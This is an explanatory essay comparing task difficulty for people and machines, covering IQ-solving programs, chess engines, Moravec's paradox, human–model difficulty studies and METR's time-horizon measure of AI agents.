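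Pritika Sanghi, a student at Monash University in Australia, wrote such a program with David Dowe, a computer scientist there. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes it as about 960 lines of code. The program identifies the type of question by looking for keywords, such as "number" and "sequence". For a number sequence, it tries a few common rules, such as adding the same amount each time, multiplying by the same amount, or adding the last two numbers. Another type of question gives "wi..nt" and asks for two letters that complete one word and begin another. The program searches a word list until it finds letters that fit, such as "de", which makes "wide" and "dent".

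The program could not attempt most of the common question types, including picture puzzles, odd-one-out questions and questions about directions. Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for random guessing on these. Its mean score over twelve tests was 96.27, close to the human average of about 100.

The program's scores varied widely between tests. It averaged 105.5 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and scored 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four. It did well on tests that relied on mathematics and logical patterns, and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. People had also retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". A small change in a question's format could make the program fail. The result is therefore strong evidence about only some IQ tests.

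IQ tests work on people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at number sequences is usually good at other kinds of reasoning, so a test can use a few kinds of question to estimate a person's other abilities. The program's score on sequences can't be used this way, because Sanghi and Dowe gave it hardly any other abilities. A question can therefore be a good measure of people's general ability even if answering it doesn't require general ability.

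In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged IBM's Watson, a computer that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to take intelligence tests that he and his colleagues would devise. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that an undergraduate had already spent a quarter of a semester writing a program that could pass some IQ tests. They agreed that IQ tests were a better model for measuring machines than single feats such as chess or *Jeopardy!*, but thought the tests had become specialised for humans.

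Psychologists could choose questions that the program would fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to using a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, so its designers have to replace it whenever machines catch up. Reading distorted letters was hard for computers in 2012, but people do it without thinking, and it is probably a poor measure of their intelligence. Completing a series is a good measure, even though a simple program could do it.

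They also objected that there is no typical group of machines on which to measure a question's difficulty. A programmer can build a machine that fails every easy question and answers every hard one. They concluded that test designers should work out difficulty mathematically from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo had already built a test of this kind, with sequences graded by the length of the shortest program that could produce them. People's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but Sanghi's program did slightly better than people on that test too. A mathematical definition makes the meaning of a difficulty rating clear, but it doesn't prevent a narrow program from scoring well.

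### What the cheap running cost leaves out

Stockfish 8 needs very little computation to play at Kasparov's level, but it took people a lot of work to discover how to write such a program. Shannon had the basic design in 1949. Alpha-beta pruning came several years later, even though chess players had always done something like it. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who noted that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had all missed it. According to Hsu, most early programs tried to imitate human thinking, and no program showed how much could be gained from more speed until Chess 4.5 in the late 1970s.

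Progress after that was gradual. AI Impacts examined the rating of the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018 and found only one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress. This suggests that programs improved through many small changes rather than one great discovery. Better software contributed to the gains, as did faster computers. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version. Over those eight years, good home computers became only about eight times as fast. Based only on fast games, hippke attributed 50 to 70% of the gain in rating to better software.

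Much of this research depended on modern computers. A 1990s computer could have run Stockfish 8, but its owner could not have developed the engine on it. In the discussion of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke explained that developers test each change to an engine by playing thousands of fast games, about 30 seconds each for Stockfish. A recent home computer examines roughly 8 million positions a second. The 1995 Pentium would need more than ten hours to examine as many positions as that computer does in 30 seconds, so a thousand test games would take it more than a year.

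How little computation a program needs for one task also doesn't show what else it can do. Programmers write a chess engine's rules for legal moves and tune its scoring on chess games. If knights moved differently, a person could start playing the new game at once, though badly, but Stockfish would keep playing the old one until someone rewrote it. Deep Blue's engineers had built the rules for moving pieces into its chips.

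McCarthy also pointed out that the ideas behind chess programs were inadequate for Go, because they relied on chess having a limited number of moves worth considering. A Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn. Even with ideal pruning, looking twelve turns ahead would mean examining 4.9 × 10^14 positions, which would take four weeks at Deep Blue's speed, compared with 41 seconds for chess. In 2017, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, by playing against itself. DeepMind still had to train it separately for each game, and training computation replaced much of the human research.

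Even within chess, early engines could not adapt as people do. In 1984 the master David Levy won all four of his games against Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was, by exploiting its weaknesses. For the 1997 match against Kasparov, Hsu's team prepared for this by making Deep Blue's scoring adjustable, and changed it between games. People therefore did some of the adapting that Deep Blue needed to win, and no figure in MIPS includes their work.

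### How language models play chess

Language models are the nearest thing we have to general systems, and many can play chess without special training. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) gives the latest ratings for several models, each of which played 32 games against eight chess engines. The ratings use the scale of Lichess, a chess website, so we can't compare them directly with hippke's. Stockfish appears several times because the researchers limited how many positions it could examine.

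| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 10 positions | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions | 2597 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions | 2838 |

GPT-5.6-Sol played about as well as Stockfish did when searching 100 positions, which takes a modern computer a tiny fraction of a second, but the language model often cost more than $15 a game. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the newer GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, and 32 games give only a rough rating, but the difference in cost is far too large for these limits to matter. How hard chess is for a machine depends heavily on whether it is a chess engine or a general system that works out each move in words.

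Language models have improved quickly, though. In August 2025, Google and its subsidiary Kaggle launched Game Arena, a contest between language models. An announcement reproduced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said the models did not play games very well at the time. *ChessArena*, by Liu, He and colleagues, tested 13 language models, and none could beat an engine that imitates human amateurs. Some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

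Some language models also attempt illegal moves, which no working chess engine does. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models played one another, with 40 games per pair. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, needed a second try less than once in five games on average. The weakest needed more than five retries in a game, and often more than ten. Most retries came later in the game, probably because the models had memorised the standard openings and then had to keep track of unfamiliar positions.

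Even among general systems, chess is a poor guide to how well a model will play another game. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but came eighth out of ten at poker and lost money. GPT-5.2, which won the most at poker, was only fourth at chess.

A general system can also use a narrow program's skill. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, then trained the combined system, Queen, to choose moves and explain them. Queen reached a rating of 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster, with about a thousandth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the leading language models. Most of the skill came from the chess network, which is rated 2987 on its own, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Early in training, when Queen was rated 1782, a version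 without the chess network lost all 32 of its games.

AI systems can also write chess engines. The coding agents in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* wrote engines and tested them in games against Stockfish. A language model that reasons through every move uses a lot of computation each time it plays. If it writes an engine first, it uses computation once to produce the program, and each move after that takes very little. The model can also draw on decades of published research into chess programming, which would not exist for a game that nobody had studied.

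## Why tasks easy for people can be hard for machines

By 1991 computers could play chess like grandmasters, but robots could barely pick up the pieces. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized machines that ranked among the top 100 players in the world, though someone had to type in the moves. Moravec wrote that roboticists had only a complex and unreliable device for finding and moving the pieces of an ordinary chess set. He traced the contrast to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but their robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed.

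In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan quotes the best-known version of the claim, from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that getting computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers was fairly easy, but giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around was "difficult or impossible".

Moravec explained this difference between people and machines by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems hard mainly because people do it badly. We also overlook how impressive our eyesight and balance are, because every person and most animals have them.

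On this explanation, how hard a task looks for a machine depends partly on how good people are at it. Evolution refined vision over hundreds of millions of years, so a robot has to see very well to match people. People started playing chess only recently and never mastered it, so a chess program has a lower standard to meet.

### Old skills under strong selection

Erdil accepts part of this but thinks a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people can. He therefore expects a skill to be hard to reproduce in a machine if it is old and if being better at it also greatly improved an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing.

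Natural selection is slow, so evolution needs both a long time and strong selection to make a species good at a skill. Even when laboratory bacteria would benefit enormously from resistance to an antibiotic, resistant individuals can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. Evolution had plenty of time to improve seeing and moving, and selection for them was strong. It also had time to improve communication, but selection for it was weak, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have improved it much.

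The argument assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution had found the best possible design for an eye and a visual cortex early on, the remaining hundreds of millions of years would have added nothing. Erdil takes AI systems' poor performance on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that evolution did keep improving. This is slightly circular, because the poor performance is also what he wants to explain.

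Erdil also expects machines to learn a task earlier if they can train on far more examples of it than a person meets in a lifetime. Language is a recent human skill and there is a great deal of text to train on, so he finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before robots that can act on their own.

Moravec had remarked that we overlook skills that everyone shares, and Erdil turns this into something we could measure. We tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outdo the typical person, or outdo us. But people differ little in traits that have been under strong selection for a long time. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's. So we rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than muscle control, while Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.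 He concludes that the wider the gap between the median and the best performers after equal training, the earlier we should expect machines to take over the task.

This forecasting rule has obvious exceptions. Almost everyone plays tic-tac-toe perfectly after a little practice, so the gap between players is close to zero, but a very short program plays it perfectly too. The gap is small because the game is trivial, not because of evolution. In football, some players are far better than others who have trained just as long, yet the game remains hard for robots. Erdil calls the gap one signal among many, and it seems useful mainly for skills that are neither trivial nor physical.

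### Which tasks people talk about

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, says the paradox is neither true nor useful. To test it, researchers would have to take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. He says nobody has done this, and that the usual examples can't replace it because they come from the tasks AI researchers find interesting.

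Researchers focus on tasks that are easy for either people or machines but not both. Football is hard for machines, but people show that it can be done, so it is a good test of progress. Searching the web is easy for machines and hard for people, so a better search engine is worth a lot of money. Measuring how bright an image is gets little attention because it is easy for both. Few researchers work on problems that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because they make no progress on them. Narayanan adds thousands of NP-complete problems to this group. Nobody knows a fast exact method for these, and most experts expect that none exists, so researchers usually work on approximate versions instead.

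This selection alone can create a negative correlation. The following table uses Narayanan's examples with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and researchers discuss every task on which people and machines differ but only a tenth of the others.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging an image's brightness, tic-tac-toe: 400 tasks, 40 discussed | Playing football: 100 tasks, 100 discussed |
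| Hard for people | Searching the web: 100 tasks, 100 discussed | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts: 400 tasks, 40 discussed |

Of the 500 tasks that are hard for people, 400 are also hard for machines, or 80%. Of the 140 such tasks that anyone discusses, only 40 are hard for machines, or 29%. With equal rows and columns like these, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and machines agree minus the share on which they differ. For all the tasks, that is

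800/1,000 − 200/1,000 = +0.60,

and for the tasks under discussion it is

80/280 − 200/280 = −0.43.

How hard a task is for people could be a good guide overall to how hard it is for machines, even though a researcher who knew only the famous examples would conclude the opposite.

This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general rule. It doesn't show that the true correlation is positive, because Narayanan has no fair sample either, and it is hard to say what one would look like. Adding two numbers, for example, could count as one task or as a separate task for every length of number. The objection also doesn't explain why football is hard for machines. Even if such cases are a small minority of all tasks, they still need an explanation, which Moravec and Erdil were trying to give.

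Narayanan doubts their explanation too. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he was thinking of 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks in a certain order. Such programs do well in small worlds with fixed rules but fail in real ones, where reasoning depends on common sense. Yet believers in the paradox usually list common sense as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

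Moravec had conceded part of this in 1991, when he wrote that AI programs showed no common sense and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He still thought engineers could perfect reasoning separately and later join it to a robot's knowledge of the world.

Narayanan offers explanations that don't involve biology. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately whether it won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. In medicine, a machine can't reason far beyond what doctors and researchers have found out. Both limits also apply to people.

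His best historical example is computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until 2012 or 2013, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the ideas behind those networks date from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Nobody could have used the paradox in 1988 to predict that machines would get good at recognising objects before they got good at household chores. The episode does fit Moravec's view that perception mostly needed much more computing power.

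### Measuring both kinds of difficulty

Since 2024, several groups have measured how hard the same tasks are for people and for language models. None of them tested a representative sample of all tasks, but their combined results show when tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five types, all easy enough for both to solve reliably. The researchers measured difficulty for people by how long a correct answer took, and for models by the number of reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model writes while working towards an answer. Among puzzles of the same type, the two measures agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

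In the same data, mazes that took people longer than other mazes also took the models longer. But arithmetic puzzles, in which the solver makes 24 out of four numbers, were the slowest type for people and the quickest for every model, while mazes were the slowest for the models and quicker than average for people. These differences between types outweigh the agreement within them. Human solving times were therefore useful for ranking mazes by their difficulty for the models, but not for comparing mazes with arithmetic puzzles.

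*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 earlier language models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and jobs such as rearranging a list. It rated each item by how likely ordinary people thought a person would be to fail it. Within each type of task, the models almost always got fewer items right as this rating rose. Yet hardly any items were easy enough for the models to answer reliably. A model might add numbers of 50 digits or more and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with few clear gains on easy ones. None of these models reasoned at length before answering, as current ones do.

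With newer models, the difficulty of a question for people and for machines can be only weakly related, even within one type of task. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) used 7,485 exam questions and results from 119,878 sittings. On questions without pictures, difficulty for students and for models correlated at only 0.32 in the first exam of the medical course and 0.33 in the second. In the first exam, at least 70% of the students missed each of 128 questions, but GPT-5.4 answered 99% of these correctly. At least two of the leading models missed each of 93 questions, on which the students averaged 56%. Only 12 questions were in both sets.

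Pictures made the exam harder for both students and models, but usually more so for the models, as Moravec would have expected. In the first exam, the students' average score was 7 points lower on questions with pictures, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 17 points and some weaker models lost far more. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points, fewer than the students.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to make participants in experiments work for their pay. Every model added three short numbers correctly every time. Average accuracy fell to 27% when the models had to count the zeros in a grid of 150 ones and zeros, and to 37% when they had to copy nine symbols such as slashes and brackets. Economists have traditionally considered the addition more demanding than the counting or copying. The models did worst on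 Sudoku, which many people also find hard, with an average accuracy of 25%.

Some of these failures are due to the set-up. The models received each task as an image and could write at most 2,048 tokens, including their reasoning. The best one still counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time. A few lines of ordinary code would count them perfectly if the grid were provided as text. The result shows what was hard for language models under these conditions, but very little about how hard counting is for machines in general.

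*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when it compared models that accept both pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six types of test. The types that were harder for the children were mostly harder for the models too, and this match was closer for the better models. But every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, which involves telling which of two shapes is a turned copy of another and which is its mirror image. This included GPT 5.3, which made no mistakes in mathematics. Within the rotation test, flat shapes were easier than solid ones for the children but harder for the models.

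*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) measures how much the office tasks that are hard for people overlap with those that are hard for AI agents, programs that operate a computer by themselves. It contains 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across an email account and a bank's website. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers called a task easy for people if it should take less than half an hour, and hard if it should take more than two hours. They tested five agents and called a task easy for agents if their average score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%.

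| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Hard | 76.3% |
| Medium | 57.4% |
| Easy | 44.4% |

Tasks that were harder for people were more often hard for agents, the opposite of what the paradox suggests. The match was worst for tasks that were easy for people. Only 11.1% of them were also easy for agents. For example, a person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

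The percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks that were easy for people, four of them hard for agents and one easy, so they are weak evidence. The researchers also looked for tasks that would challenge agents, which excludes most tasks that are easy for both people and agents. In the first version of OSWorld, the median task took a person about two minutes, and by 2026 the best agents completed around 80% of the tasks. Adding those tasks to the new ones would make human and machine difficulty look much more alike.

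Other results vary. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 task-language combinations. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds little or no correlation for most of its question sets. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong. A very capable model can weaken the correlation by solving nearly everything, because its few remaining errors may have little to do with what people find hard.

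Researchers also disagree about what a strong correlation would mean. In November 2025 MIT News reported a study by de Varda and colleagues, who found that the kinds of problem that take people longest also need the most processing from reasoning models. They concluded that the models' reasoning closely resembles people's. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues reply in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that a correlation can't establish this. The time people take would be useful to a forecaster even if models reasoned differently and the match were a coincidence. But a forecaster who doesn't know why human time and model processing match can't tell whether they will still match on a new type of task, and Wang and colleagues' puzzles show that the relationship can reverse.

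### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

Most people who use AI have no such measurements and judge it by what they would expect of a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested how strong this habit is with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem did not correlate with how difficult the problem was for people.

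Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems, and 222 others to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. For each 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's human failure rate, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The prediction for ChatGPT shouldn't have fallen at all. Participants also drew the wrong conclusions from seeing ChatGPT's answers. They lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

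That would be reasonable if ability were a single quantity and every problem had a fixed place on the same scale. A person who can't add 20 and 30 probably can't do calculus. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people made the same assumption in another experiment. They expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

The assumption can lead to bad decisions about when to use AI. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a person and giving it to an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After making all 60 choices and seeing the result of each, 34% of the participants still wanted to use the AI for every problem. They seem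 to have inferred from its better results on the hard problems that it must be better at the easy ones too.

That was the result when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. When the AI was presented as a plain "black box", only 15% of participants chose it for everything, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

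Dreyfuss and Raux also tried this outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that were all useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. A person might have made some of these misunderstandings, but others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the bizarre ones, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, and a strange mistake was a poor guide to how often it was right.

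In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could train chatbots to avoid the mistakes that most damage trust, instead of simply maximising answer quality. This would make a chatbot's failures easier for people to interpret, but the chatbot might fail more often overall.

It is sensible to project human difficulty onto models to some extent, because researchers have found that human and model difficulty are positively correlated within many types of task. If an anagram is long and obscure, for example, there is reason to expect a model to do worse on it. The participants were wrong to rely on human difficulty for a model and a set of problems where it was no help, and to keep doing so after the results were available.

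### The forecasts and 2026

In December 2024, Erdil forecast that machines would take over the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, the writing of novels and music, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it requires dexterity. He didn't expect working in person to protect a job by itself, since teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person without needing unusual physical skill.

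The forecast for mathematics has held up very well. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that recent breakthroughs on long-standing open problems put the latest AI systems on par with highly skilled human researchers, and later results went further. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October that solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was found with AI. In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page counterexample.

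The October results are unusual because we know how many problems the model attempted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, put the number at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made headway on about one in eleven. For now, the rest belong with the tasks that are hard for both people and machines, a category in Narayanan's table that gets little attention.

Erdil's successful prediction is some evidence against Narayanan's claim that the paradox has no predictive power. But evolution may not be the reason it succeeded. Answers in mathematics can also be checked quickly and reliably, which Narayanan said is not true of legal reasoning. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such checking. We would expect rapid progress in mathematics whether the cause was recent evolution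 or easy checking, so Erdil's success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

We could tell the two explanations apart by looking at skills that are recent but hard to check, such as legal argument or running a company. Machines should master such skills early if Erdil's explanation is right and late if Narayanan's is, though Erdil expected a shortage of data to slow progress in management. In November 2026, Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones, which favours Narayanan's explanation.

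His broader scepticism about reasoning has fared worse. He described reasoning that could replace human experts in law or scientific research as an unsolved problem, though he allowed that a breakthrough could prove him wrong, and he has based much of his writing on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. That idea is no longer tenable, at least in mathematics. The models also learned to do mathematics without having to see or move as an animal does, though they trained on text by people who had, and may have picked up some of that older knowledge second-hand.

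Moravec's forecast about reasoning was good. He wrote in 1991 that reasoning programs 40 years later, on computers a million times as fast, "should be quite superhuman". But he had also said that abstract thought was not intrinsically difficult, and the mathematics machines do in 2026 doesn't support that. Machines could do some reasoning early on, but reasoning at research level took enormous neural networks and vast amounts of computation to train them.

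He was much too optimistic about robots. He expected the first general-purpose ones between 2000 and 2010, with the brainpower of a reptile and the ability to clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and weed lawns. He expected robots that learned from experience by 2020, and machines with a person's full range of reasoning only in the 2030s, after robots had acquired the skills of animals. The order has been reversed. Language models do research mathematics, while the household robots in wide use still mostly vacuum floors and mow lawns. Narayanan's essay lists a robot that folds clothes and loads the dishwasher among the things people are still waiting for.

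Erdil's forecast that physical work would take longer to automate has also been right so far, though two years is a short test. The lack of robots in homes is weaker evidence than the proofs, because a robot that can fold clothes in a laboratory may still be too expensive, slow or dangerous for a family to buy. Narayanan stresses that even breakthrough technologies take a long time to reach most users. He also warns against taking comfort from slow progress in robotics, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision.

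Driving requires constant perception and quick reactions, so on Erdil's account it should have been among the harder jobs to automate. The company Waymo began testing its self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and according to Narayanan self-driving cars are now much safer than human drivers. This progress was slower than that of language models at mathematics, but faster than progress towards a robot that can tidy a kitchen. A car moves along marked roads and mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle thousands of different objects without breaking them. Driving and tidying draw on the same ancient abilities, so a forecaster couldn't have used their evolutionary age to predict which would be automated first.

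## Measuring difficulty by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An AI agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's chart of rising time horizons is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. In the puzzle study by Wang and colleagues, human solving times were useful for ranking mazes but misleading for comparing mazes with arithmetic. Time horizons could have the same problem, because METR puts very different tasks on a single scale.

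### From human time to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest 66 take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. They include finding simple facts on Wikipedia, which takes about a minute, and working out from examples how to convert data files to a different format, then writing a program to do it, which takes 56 minutes. The other seven are engineering problems from machine-learning research, which METR rates at eight hours each.

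METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. This method ignores failed attempts, which made up almost half of all attempts at the longer tasks, so a task that most people fail can get a short time if a few experts finish it quickly. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

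Kwa and colleagues then gave the same tasks to agents built on language models, which could run commands and see the results. Each agent made about eight attempts at each task, and a program scored them. The researchers fitted this curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The curve resembles those of item response theory, a statistical method for designing exams, but METR takes each task's difficulty from human time instead of inferring it from right and wrong answers.

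The average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × 2)) = 1 / (1 + 3.32) = 23%.

To succeed 80% of the time, the agent needs odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The task must therefore be 2^2.31, or about five, times shorter than two hours, which is 24 minutes. The same agent's chances at other lengths are:

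| Time the task takes people | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objects that 50% is a low bar. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR has no data for 95% or 99% success, though reliability has been the main problem with AI of this kind. If we extend the curve in the example, the agent reaches 99% only on tasks that take people about 36 seconds. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate, because the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% one, every 204 days compared with 207. This is a fair defence of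 the growth rate, but someone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time still can't use a 50% horizon to choose its tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

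A 12-hour horizon refers to how long people take, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also doesn't include the cost of running the agent. METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily divide it into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, the annotators who spent 28,000 hours drawing boxes for Open Images were repeating a 7.4-second task millions of times.

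### Why longer tasks are usually harder for agents

METR's reasons for measuring difficulty in human time are partly practical. An ordinary test of AI stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and there is no obvious way to compare scores on different tests. Human time puts models from GPT-2 to much newer ones on a single scale, in a unit anyone can understand.

Human time also predicts how well agents do. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. The failed attempts it sampled fit this explanation. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of 31 sampled failures by an early version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1,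 a later model, so much of the progress between the two came from recovering better from mistakes.

The philosopher Toby Ord has noted, however, that an agent's results should follow a different curve from METR's if it has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of getting through each of the four two-hour stretches in an eight-hour task. Its chance of finishing the task would be 0.5^4, or 6%, compared with 23% on METR's curve. It would reach 80% success on tasks of 39 minutes instead of 24.

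Results for individual tasks suggest that random mistakes are only part of the explanation. METR put the horizon of GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes were equally likely in every minute of every task, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. Some other difference between the tasks, which human time doesn't measure, must make GPT-5 succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others.

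The 80% figure sounds better than this because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. Over such a range, even a rough measure of difficulty will correlate strongly with success. We can use human time to predict that an agent is more likely to pick out a shell script than to complete a day of engineering. It is much less useful for predicting which of two jobs an agent is more likely to complete when each would take a person an afternoon.

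### The same curve in other fields

If the relationship between human time and success held only for software, time horizons would measure only programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the same kind of analysis to nine existing tests, including science questions, mathematics contests, programming contests and computer use.

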